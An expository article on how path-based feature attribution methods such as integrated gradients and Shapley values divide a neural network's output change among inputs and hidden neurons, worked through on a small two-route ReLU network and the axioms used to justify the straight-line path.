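# Path choice and path-specific effects in attributing a network's output through its layers

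## What is being divided, and a small network to divide it in

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain why a neural network produced a particular output. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts out a number, such as a score for "dog". An attribution method compares that score with the score for some reference input, splits the difference into shares, and assigns each share to a part of the input or the network. Engineers use the shares to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

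There are dozens of these methods, and they often give different shares for the same prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the inputs in the same order. Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes or crude approximations, but much of it remains even when there are no mistakes and every number inside the network can be inspected. A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show this.

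### Neurons, layers and gradients

A *neuron* is a place in the network that holds a number, its *activation*. To get that number, the network multiplies each of the neuron's inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Together with a negative bias, it acts as a threshold. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "dog" neuron whose weighted inputs add up to about 3.6 and whose bias is −5. The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs 0.

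Neurons come in *layers*: an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. In the simplest design, each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before it. A *skip connection* carries a number around one or more layers and adds it to their output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used such connections in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to train image networks of up to 152 layers. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a skip connection at every layer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that information can therefore always bypass any component a researcher studies.

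The *gradient* of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For a single ReLU neuron, the rate is the weight on that input while the sum inside the ReLU is positive, and 0 while the sum is negative. For longer chains, the *chain rule* multiplies the rates along each chain from the input to the output and adds the products. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) explains that training uses the same arithmetic to compute the derivative of the network's error with respect to each weight, layer by layer. Attribution methods mostly use the derivative of the output with respect to the input instead.

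### Attribution, baseline, completeness, intervention

An *attribution*, or *credit*, is the number a method assigns to an input, a neuron or a chain of connections as its share of a change in the output. The *baseline* is the reference input from which the method measures the change. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) motivate the baseline by pointing out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a situation where the cause is absent. They suggest an all-black image as the baseline for an image classifier.

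*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that the output itself cannot be divided up without a baseline. If a network outputs the same nonzero constant c for every input, no input has any influence, so any sensible rule sets every credit to 0, and the credits cannot add up to c. Dividing the change from a baseline avoids this problem, because that change is c − c = 0.

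The credit each input receives depends on the choice of baseline, though. Sarpong and Commey consider the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, a standard method gives each input a credit of 1/2. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the same method gives the whole 1 to x₂, since x₁ is the same at both points. Both answers are correct, because each compares (1, 1) with a different baseline.

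*Completeness* is the requirement that all the credits sum exactly to the change in output. Game theorists call it efficiency, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a sanity check on the accounting, and a clearly desirable one where the number itself matters, as when a model sets an insurance premium. (Whether credits really have to add up is a matter of dispute.)

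To *intervene* on a neuron is to overwrite its activation with a chosen value and recompute everything after it. The new value can be the neuron's activation on another input, its average activation over many inputs, or a constant, typically 0. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) writes an intervention as do(z = z₂), in the notation of causal inference, and treats the network's computation as a causal graph. In that graph, a *mediator* is an intermediate neuron through which an input affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the network on one input and save its activations, run it on a second input while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and look at how the output changes.

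### The two-route network

Take a network with a single input x, one hidden neuron m and an output y:

m = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = ReLU(x + m − 1)

The weight from x to m is 2, and the bias of m is −1. The output neuron receives m with weight 1 and x with weight 1, the x input coming over a skip connection. Its bias is −1. So x affects y both directly and through the mediator m.

Let the baseline be x = 0 and the actual input x = 1. At the baseline, m = ReLU(−1) = 0 and y = ReLU(−1) = 0. At the actual input, m = ReLU(1) = 1 and y = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The output increases by 1. How much of that increase comes from x acting directly, and how much from x acting through m?

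The gradient at a single point is not enough to account for the change in y. As x rises from 0 to 1, m stays at 0 until x passes 1/2, and y stays at 0 until x passes 2/3. After that, y = 3x − 2. By the chain rule, the slope of 3 is the sum of 1 from the direct connection and 2 × 1 through m. Since x moves by 1, the gradient at the actual input would predict a change of 3 in y, and the gradient at the baseline would predict 0. The actual change is 1.

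A more obvious experiment is to remove one part at a time and measure how much the output drops. If we hold m at its baseline value of 0 and keep the direct input at 1, then y = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. This removes the whole output, so m gets a credit of 1.

Next, we set the direct input to 0 and leave m at 1. This takes a more precise intervention than overwriting a neuron, because the connection from x to y has to carry a 0 while the connection from x to m still carries a 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of intervention path patching. The result is y = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The whole output is lost again, so the direct input also gets a credit of 1.

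That makes 2 units of credit for a change of 1. All four combinations are easy to tabulate:

| Direct input to y | Activation of m | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On these values the output neuron is an AND gate, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. No single value of x produces the two middle rows, so they occur only under intervention.

Adding one part at a time to the baseline instead does no better, because either part alone leaves y at 0 and the credits sum to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda stress this asymmetry. In an AND gate, breaking either part has an effect and restoring either part has none, while in an OR gate the reverse is true. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small OR-like example, a network whose output has already reached its ceiling when both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 changes nothing, so neither input gets credit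 under removal. Outside machine learning, *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) defines leave-one-out attribution for investment decisions and gives a case where it allocates none of the performance to either of two features.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) explains where the surplus comes from. It splits an output into effects that each input has by itself and *interactions*, which appear only when several inputs are present together. Removal credits every input with the whole of each interaction it takes part in. In the paper's example, a score for "study room" gets 3 points for a book and 2 more if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present, for a total of 5. Removing the book lowers the score by 5, and removing the desk or the lamp alone lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 9 because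 the joint 2 points are counted three times. In the two-route network the entire output is joint, and removal counts it twice. Deng and colleagues hold that a faithful method should divide each interaction among its participants exactly once. This rule fixes the total but doesn't determine each participant's share.

Moving the baseline also changes the surplus. If the baseline is x = 1/2, where m and y are both still 0, holding m at its baseline value again lowers y by 1, but holding the direct input at 1/2 lowers y by only 1/2. Removal therefore gives 1.5 units of credit for the same rise of 1 in y.

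The removal results are still correct. Without m there would be no output, and the same is true of the direct input. Epidemiologists have long accepted sums like this. In *The causal pie model*, Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014) discuss phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. The gene causes 100% of cases, and so does the diet. The three researchers see no contradiction, because on their account the percentages for different causes have no fixed total. But dividing the disease, or y, into shares needs a method other than removal.

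### Why researchers set weights by hand

When an attribution method gives a strange answer on a trained network, the method may be at fault, or the network may really be doing something strange. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to tell these apart. The two-route network is a toy example, but we can work out exactly what it computes, so we can't blame a strange answer on unknown behavior in the network.

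Designing the training data carefully does not get around this. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and objects near the edge were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre. An attribution that gave the central objects no credit would have been right about the network, even though it would have looked wrong to anyone going by the design of the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves, in an image classifier with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. One part of it detects a colour by computing ReLU(R + G + B − 2), where R, G and B are each 1 if a pixel's red, green or blue value matches the target. This is the output neuron of the two-route network with one more input. When all three values match, the output is 1, but removing the inputs one at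 a time would assign a total credit of 3.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a working transformer, so that researchers can check an interpretation of the model against the program. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 transformer circuits, all descended from Tracr programs, with 163 annotated components whose roles are known from the source code.

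Knowing a component's role does not tell us its share of the output. A network's weights fully determine what it does. For the two-route network, the two formulas describe this completely, including what would happen under any intervention, but they don't determine how to divide a result that two parts produce only together. Two people can agree on every row of the table and still split the 1 differently. Sundararajan and colleagues concede this about the function min(x₁, x₂) as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Their method gives the whole change of 1 to x₁, while a rival method gives 1/2 to each input. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

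Sometimes a network's design suggests how to divide the credit. Zhang and colleagues built theirs so that every relevant pixel affects the output equally, so equal credit is the natural expectation. It is less clear what equal treatment would mean in the two-route network. The direct input and m are interchangeable in the formula for y, but not in the network as a whole. As x rises, the direct input climbs steadily from the start, while m stays at 0 until halfway and then climbs twice as fast.

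This difference is easiest to describe as a curve, but "path" has more than one meaning in the literature. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for a connection between two components, causal researchers use it for a chain of such connections, and Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a curve of values from the baseline to the actual input. Here, a *route* is a chain of connections, and an *integration path* is a curve of values. The two-route network has the routes x → y and x → m → y. As x rises, the pair (direct input, m) traces one possible integration path, from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0) and then in a straight line to (1, 1). Other curves join the same endpoints, and depending on which is used, a method that respects completeness can give the direct route anything from none to all of the total of 1.

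## How a path becomes credit, and why two paths disagree

Over a very short stretch of an integration path, each coordinate's share of the change in output is the distance it moves times the slope of the output in that coordinate. A path method adds up these shares from the baseline to the actual input. The slopes vary from place to place, so each coordinate's total depends on the path, but the totals always sum to the difference in output between the baseline and the input.

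### Why the shares always add up

Let f be the output as a function of the coordinates x₁, …, xₙ. Let γ(t) be the point that the path has reached at time t, with γ(0) the baseline and γ(1) the actual input. The credit of coordinate i is

creditᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient, or slope, of the output in coordinate i, and γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which coordinate i is moving. A coordinate gets credit only when it is moving and the output responds to it. Sundararajan and colleagues call the result *integrated gradients* when the path is the straight line. Each coordinate then moves at a constant speed, so its credit is the distance it travels times the output's average slope in that coordinate along the line. In practice they estimate that average from 20 to 300 gradient computations.

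The proof of completeness is short. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the change in output, f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the credits. This equality is the gradient theorem, the fundamental theorem of calculus for curves. The sum is the same for every path between the same two endpoints, but the individual credits can differ from path to path.

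The proof needs f to be continuous. ReLU networks are continuous because they have kinks but no jumps. A decision tree's output jumps at thresholds and is constant between them, so every slope is 0 and the credits would sum to 0 however much the output changed. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends the straight-line method to such models by assigning credit for each jump separately.

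Kinks can also cause trouble if a path runs along one instead of crossing it. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slopes of max are undefined where the two coordinates are equal, which is everywhere on this line. We can write max with a ReLU as either x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the slope of a ReLU at 0 counts as 0, the first version gives all the credit to x₂ and the second gives it all to x₁, although both compute the same function. Game theorists later repaired the formula by averaging over small random displacements from the line, as Neyman (2001) explains in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*. For a symmetric function like max, the repaired formula gives each coordinate half the credit.

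### Crowds, corn and telephone bills

The straight-line formula is much older than deep learning and comes from the problem of dividing money. In game theory, a *cooperative game* assigns a worth to every group of players, and the problem is how to divide the full group's worth among the players. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed what we now call the *Shapley value*. The players join one at a time, and each raises the group's worth by some amount on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders in which the players could join. For n players there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders.

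Some games have so many small players that it is convenient to treat their number as infinite. Neyman's example is a stockholder vote in which a few people hold large blocks and an "ocean" of others hold very little. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games in which no individual player has special significance. They published the theory as a book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, in 1974.

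For smooth games of this kind, the average over arrival orders becomes an integral along a straight line. If a huge number of players arrive in random order, those present at any moment are almost certainly a representative sample. When 30% of the players have arrived, so has about 30% of each type. The groups that matter to the average are therefore scaled-down copies of the full group, which lie on the straight line from nobody to everybody. Neyman calls these groups perfect samples and the integral the diagonal formula.

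The same formula can divide a cost. In an illustration from Samet and colleagues, a producer makes several types of corn and piles them into one heap. Every speck of corn is a player, and the worth of a set of specks is the cost of producing just that set. The value gives each type a share of the total cost. The producer would get the same shares by raising output from nothing to the full amount, keeping the proportions of the types fixed, and charging each type its marginal cost at each point. This calculation is the path formula with a straight line as the path and zero as the baseline.

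Billera, Heath and Raanan had already applied the idea in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978) to an organisation that buys telephone services in bulk and has to recover the money from many small users. The rates had to be "fair" and had to cover all costs, and the second requirement is completeness. Samet and Tauman report that Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills. In 1982 two pairs of researchers derived the same prices from purely economic conditions, according to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988).

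In cost sharing, the baseline is always zero demand, and costs normally rise with demand. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, allowed any two endpoints and let the function fall as well as rise, so credits could be negative. They had in mind changes in quantities such as a company's advertising bill or a basketball team's points total. In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the straight-line path to deep networks. Researchers have since tried other paths. Sarpong and Commey list adaptive paths, paths through blurred versions of an image, and paths from a generative model.

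### Moving one coordinate at a time

The Shapley value is also an average of path methods. The baseline and the actual input are opposite corners of a box, and each order of switching the coordinates gives a path along the box's edges. Only one coordinate changes along each edge, so it gets all the credit for that edge. This credit is the integral of f's slope along the edge, which equals the difference in f between the edge's two ends. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, point out that Shapley values can therefore be computed from the values of f at the corners, without computing an integral. Each of the n! edge paths satisfies completeness, so their average does too.

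The straight line and the Shapley value divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently between (0, 0) and (1, 3). On the straight line, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the minimum is x₁, the slope in x₂ is 0, and x₁ gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over the edge paths, which change one coordinate at a time. On each edge path, the first coordinate to move leaves the minimum at 0, and the second raises it to 1 and gets all the credit. Each coordinate moves second in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is half the credit.

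Edge paths and the straight line are related even when there are only two coordinates, as the diagonal formula suggests. Sun and Sundararajan describe cutting the box into a grid of smaller boxes and taking random walks along the grid lines. In effect, this divides each coordinate's movement into many small steps and shuffles all the steps together. As the grid gets finer, the walks concentrate around the diagonal, and for reasonably regular functions the average credits approach those of the straight line. The Aumann-Shapley method treats each coordinate's movement as many tiny steps, whereas the Shapley value treats it as one.

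### Where a path crosses the threshold

In the two-route network, y = ReLU(x + m − 1). We treat x (as it arrives over the skip connection) and m as coordinates that we can set independently, and we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The line x + m = 1 cuts the square of possible values in half. Below the line, y and both slopes are 0. Above it, y = x + m − 1 and both slopes are 1.

Any path on which neither coordinate decreases crosses the line at some point (c, 1 − c), where c is between 0 and 1. Neither coordinate gets credit before the crossing, because y is constant there. After the crossing, each coordinate gets credit equal to its remaining increase, which is 1 − c for x and c for m.

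| Path | Crossing point | Credit of direct input | Credit of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input first, then m | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| m first, then direct input | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Straight line | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any other crossing | (c, 1 − c) | 1 − c | c |

The coordinate that moves last gets all the credit, because the other has finished moving by the time y begins to rise. Other paths can produce any split in between. Any path through (0.1, 0.9) gives the direct input a credit of 0.9, regardless of how it gets there or what it does afterwards. The curve that the network itself traces as its input increases crosses the boundary where y begins to rise at yet another point.

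A weighted average of the two edge paths can produce any of these splits as well. If the order that starts with the direct input has weight c and the other order has weight 1 − c, the credits are again 1 − c and c. Sun and Sundararajan proved something similar for any number of coordinates, provided that f is a sum of products in which no variable appears twice. For such functions, every path gives the same credits as some weighted average of the one-at-a-time orders, however the path curves. (Causal researchers have their own names for what these orders measure.)

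Moving last is an advantage only because this network has a threshold. If the output instead had a ceiling, as in min(1, x + m), both slopes would be 1 below the line x + m = 1 and 0 above it. A path crossing that line at (c, 1 − c) would give c to x and 1 − c to m. The coordinate that moved first would get all the credit, because it would bring the output to 1 on its own.

A path that turns back can give negative credit to a coordinate that rises overall. Suppose a path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and returns to (0, 0). m gets a credit of 1 on the way up the right-hand side, x gets −1 on the way back along the top, and y doesn't change on the other two sides. If the path then goes to (1, 1) by raising the direct input first, m gets another 1. The final credits are −1 for x and 2 for m, which still sum to 1. Sun and Sundararajan rule this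 out by requiring each coordinate to move only towards its final value. With that restriction, a coordinate that rises can't get negative credit if raising it never lowers the output.

### The area between two paths

Each extra lap around the square would move another 1 of credit from x to m. The amount depends on what the loop encloses, and we can likewise compare any two paths by looking at the region between them.

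Plot x horizontally and m vertically, and take two paths with the same endpoints, one above the other. At a given value of x, the upper path has a larger m. The slope of f in x may be different there. The difference is however much that slope changes as m rises from the lower path to the upper one. The rate of this change is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂m, which measures how much the effect of x on the output depends on m. Adding up the differences over all values of x gives

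credit of x on the upper path − credit of x on the lower path = ∬ ∂²f/∂x∂m dx dm

where the double integral covers the region between the two paths. The credit of m differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, because the total is the same for both paths. This is Green's theorem, the two-dimensional case of Stokes' theorem. Sun and Sundararajan used it to compare path methods in 2011, and Ward and colleagues used it again in 2020 to compare the ones common in machine learning.

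The product xm is the simplest case. Its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the two edge paths enclose the whole unit square, so switching paths moves a credit of 1 from one coordinate to the other.

In the two-route network, the slopes are constant except at the line x + m = 1, where they jump from 0 to 1, so all the interaction is on that line. The second derivative doesn't exist there, but we can round off the corner of the ReLU and then let the rounding shrink to zero. In the limit, the double integral becomes the horizontal width of the piece of the line between the two paths. The straight path crosses the line at x = 1/2, and the path with the direct input first crosses it at x = 1. The piece between them is therefore 1/2 wide, which matches the difference in the direct input's credit between those two rows of the table.

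If the mixed derivatives are all 0, every path gives the same credits. This happens when f is *additive*, meaning a constant plus a sum of terms that each contain only one variable:

f = constant + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The individual terms can be arbitrarily nonlinear. The slope in xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so its integral is the change in fᵢ between the baseline and the actual value, however the other coordinates change along the path. Ward and colleagues' first theorem also covers additive functions with jumps, where an argument from derivatives would fail. They treat each term as a separate function. Variables that don't appear in a term should get no credit for it, so the one variable that does must get the term's whole change.

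The reverse also holds for smooth functions. If a mixed derivative is nonzero somewhere inside the box, we can draw two paths that are identical except for passing on opposite sides of a small patch around that point. Their credits differ by the integral of that derivative over the patch.

### When the straight line and the Shapley value agree

The straight-line path and the average of the two edge paths can give the same credit even though other paths give different answers. Suppose f contains products of two variables, such as 3x₁x₂, in addition to its additive terms. The mixed derivative of f with respect to x₁ and x₂ is then constant, and the credit that two paths in the plane give x₁ differs by that constant times the area between them. The straight line cuts the rectangle between baseline and input into two equal triangles, so moving from it to one edge path adds as much to the credit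 of x₁ as moving to the other subtracts, and the two changes cancel in the average.

Ward and colleagues prove this for any number of variables in their second theorem. With more than two coordinates, a pair of paths bounds a surface instead of a flat region, and the general form of Stokes' theorem applies. They match each order with its reverse, for example x₂, x₃, x₁ with x₁, x₃, x₂, and show that the deviations from the straight line cancel within each pair. So the Aumann-Shapley method and the Shapley value give identical credits for every function made up of additive terms and pairwise products.

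Sun and Sundararajan had already shown that the two methods also agree on functions with longer products, as long as no variable appears twice in the same product. One of their examples is a firm whose spending is the product of the quantity it buys, the unit price in a foreign currency and the exchange rate. The quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Both methods assign about 8.6 of this increase to quantity, 62.3 to price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values would give 18, 82.5 and 30, for a total of 130.5.

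Sun and Sundararajan also proved a converse, that if the two methods agree for every choice of endpoints, f must be a sum of additive terms and products of this kind. For a single choice of endpoints, the methods can still agree by coincidence. In the two-route network, both give x and m one half each between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the diagonal crosses the line x + m = 1 halfway between the axes.

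The straight-line path and the Shapley value no longer agree when the baseline moves to x = 1/2. The hidden neuron is still at 0 there, so the path runs from (1/2, 0) to (1, 1). The straight line between these points crosses x + m = 1 at (2/3, 1/3), which gives 1/3 to the direct input and 2/3 to m. Switching the direct input first gives 0 to the direct input and 1 to m, and switching m first gives 1/2 to each. The Shapley value is the average of these two results, 1/4 to the direct input and 3/4 to m.

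### The example of a²b

The function f = a²b shows the same disagreement without any kinks. Let a and b both go from 0 to 1, so that f also rises from 0 to 1. The slope in a is 2ab and the slope in b is a². On the straight line, a = b = t, and the credits are

credit of a = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

credit of b = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3

Along the edges, f stays at 0 while the first variable moves, so whichever variable moves second gets the full credit of 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives each variable one half.

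We can also find the gap between 2/3 and 1/2 from areas. With a plotted horizontally and b vertically, the mixed derivative 2a increases to the right, and the region below the diagonal contains more of the square's right-hand side than the region above it. Integrating 2a gives 2/3 below the diagonal and 1/3 above. The straight-line credit of a equals its credit on the lower edge path plus 2/3, and also its credit on the upper edge path minus 1/3. Averaging the two expressions shows that the straight line gives a more credit than the Shapley value does, by half of 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/6.

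If we divide each variable's movement into k equal steps and average over every order of the steps, the credit of a is 2/3 − 1/(6k). As k grows, the credit rises from the first answer, 1/2, towards the second, 2/3. It is 1/2 for a single step, 7/12 for two steps and 0.65 for ten.

We can also explain the 2/3 by writing the function as a × a × b and treating the two a's as separate inputs. By symmetry, each of the three factors gets 1/3 under either method, so the two a's together get 2/3. If we merge them back into one input, the straight line still gives that input 2/3, because the two a's were already moving together. The Shapley value gives it only 1/2, because it now divides the credit equally between two inputs instead of three.

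The straight-line credit depends on a different choice, the scale on which we measure a variable. If we replace a with u = a², which also goes from 0 to 1, the function becomes ub, a pairwise product, and both methods now give each variable 1/2. As Ward and colleagues note, rescaling a variable nonlinearly never changes its Shapley value, which depends only on f at the corners of the box. But the rescaling does change the variable's straight-line credit, here from 2/3 to 1/2, because a straight line in u and b is the curve b = a² in the original variables.

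## The reasons given for preferring one path

Every path satisfies completeness, so preferring one path requires another reason. One approach is to list properties that any reasonable division should have and prove that only one method has them all. Another is to keep the path close to the network's training data. Many recent papers instead let the path adapt to the image or the network and compare the results on benchmarks.

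### The axioms

Researchers call the properties *axioms*, and most of them come from the theory of cost sharing. Besides completeness, six matter here, all defined by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*:

- *Dummy*: an input that never affects the output gets no credit.
- *Linearity*: the credits for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate credits. If we average the outputs of two networks, each input's credit is the average of its two credits.
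- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function give the same credits, whatever their internal design.
- *Symmetry*: suppose swapping two inputs never changes the output. If the two have the same baseline value and the same actual value, they get equal credit.
- *Affine scale invariance*: changing the unit or zero point of an input, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves every credit unchanged.
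- *Non-decreasing positivity*: if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual values, no input gets negative credit.

Any path we fix without looking at the function f has the first three properties, because the path formula uses only the slopes of f. Implementation invariance makes sense as a requirement for the credits of inputs, but less sense for those of hidden neurons, since two networks can compute the same function through different neurons.

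### Friedman's theorem and the 2017 claim

Most of the later claims rest on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. In his setting, f is a smooth cost function that is zero when nobody demands anything and never falls as demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. Friedman proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is a *mixture* of path methods. A mixture is a weighted average of the credits from several paths, possibly infinitely many, each of which moves every coordinate only towards its final value. The paths and their weights can depend on the baseline and the actual input, but not on f. The straight-line method and the Shapley value are both mixtures, since the first puts all its weight on one path and the second averages over edge paths.

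In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks and made two claims that do not hold as stated. The first is that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the problem with the first. A network's output, unlike a cost, can fall as an input rises, so an attribution method for networks has to allow negative credits. Once it does, paths that turn back also satisfy all four axioms. One is the path described earlier that goes once around the square before ending at (1, 1), which gives −1 to the direct input of the two-route network and 2 to m. No mixture of Friedman's paths can produce these credits, because his paths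 never turn back and so give neither coordinate negative credit in this network.

Adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity repairs the claim, which Lundstrom and colleagues prove using linearity. Even if f falls in places, we can add a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and we can subtract the linear function's credits, which are the same on all of his paths. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original four axioms alone imply that a method is a mixture of paths of any kind.

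Non-decreasing positivity is hard to object to for inputs, because few people would want to give x a credit of −1 when raising x can never lower the output. The axiom is more doubtful for hidden neurons, whose activations can rise and then fall while the inputs move steadily. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that useful methods for crediting neurons follow such paths.

The repaired theorem doesn't narrow the choice much. For the output neuron of the two-route network, it still allows every split in which neither share is negative.

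### Why symmetry is not enough

Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that the straight line is not the only path that satisfies symmetry. The axiom applies only to inputs that share both a starting value and an ending value, so a path can move those inputs together and move the others differently.

*Serial cost sharing* is a natural example. All the inputs move at the same speed, and each one stops when it reaches its final value. Take f = ab, with a going from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 2. On the straight line, a = t and b = 2t, and the credits are

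credit of a = ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 1

credit of b = ∫₀¹ t · 2 dt = 1

The serial cost sharing path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 2). On the first leg, f rises from 0 to 1, and a and b get 1/2 each. On the second leg, only b changes, so it gets all of f's rise from 1 to 2. The final credits are 1/2 for a and 3/2 for b.

Swapping a and b doesn't change the product ab, but the symmetry axiom doesn't apply here because the two inputs have different final values. Serial cost sharing also satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and non-decreasing positivity.

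Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered a stronger version of symmetry, in which swapping the inputs' values also swaps their credits. Serial cost sharing satisfies this too, because it treats all inputs alike. Their own counterexample uses straight paths except between (1, 0) and (2, 1), where the path goes around a corner, and between the mirror images of those points, where it goes around the mirror-image corner.

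### What singles out the straight line

Serial cost sharing fails scale invariance, as Ward and colleagues noted in their comparison of paths. If we measure b in units twice as large, b goes from 0 to 1 and the function becomes 2ab. The two inputs now increase together along the whole path, so each gets a credit of 1, whereas before a got 1/2 and b got 3/2.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the straight line is the only single path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, provided that each coordinate moves only towards its final value. Leaving aside inputs that don't change, we can change units so that the baseline is (0, …, 0) and the actual input is (1, …, 1). Symmetry then applies to every pair of coordinates, because they all start and finish at the same values. If xᵢ were larger than xⱼ over some stretch of the path, we could clip the product xᵢxⱼ so that it changes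 only on that stretch. This function treats the two inputs alike, but xⱼ would get more credit, because the function's slope with respect to xⱼ is xᵢ, the larger of the two. That would violate symmetry, so the coordinates must stay equal along the whole path, which makes it straight. It stays straight when we change the units back.

The case for preferring one path therefore depends on the axiom of scale invariance. The axiom is convincing when a model takes a patient's temperature and age, because the credits shouldn't depend on whether the hospital records Celsius or Fahrenheit. It is less convincing for the pixels of an image, which share one brightness scale, because nobody has a reason to convert a single pixel to another unit.

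The case for the axiom is strong for hidden ReLU neurons because their scale is arbitrary. In the two-route network, we can double m to ReLU(4x − 2) and halve its weight into the output without changing y for any x. Serial cost sharing gives 1/2 each to the direct input and m before this change, but 1/3 to the direct input and 2/3 to m after it. The straight line gives 1/2 each in both cases.

But this reasoning seems to support more than affine scale invariance. If credits shouldn't depend on the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, it's unclear why they should depend on the choice between a length and its square. Straight-line credits change under such nonlinear conversions, as the example of a²b showed, but Shapley values don't. The Shapley value also satisfies all six axioms, and the theorem excludes it only by assuming a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that assumption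 on the grounds that the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is a good practical reason to use the straight line, but it doesn't make the straight line's credits more accurate.

Their other theorems replace the single-path assumption with a different axiom. One such axiom is *proportionality*, under which each input gets credit in proportion to its size if the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. Suppose two people invest a = 1 and b = 2 dollars in a venture that returns nothing on the first 2 dollars and one dollar for each dollar after that. The return is ReLU(a + b − 2), which is 1. Proportionality gives the investors 1/3 and 2/3, and so does the straight-line path. The Shapley value gives them 1/2 each, since there is no return unless both invest. Serial cost sharing gives everything to the second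 investor, because a has stopped increasing by the time the total reaches 2.

Proportionality, combined with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, rules out every path except the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. Even when two investors split a profit, the smaller one could reasonably object that the larger one would have earned nothing alone.

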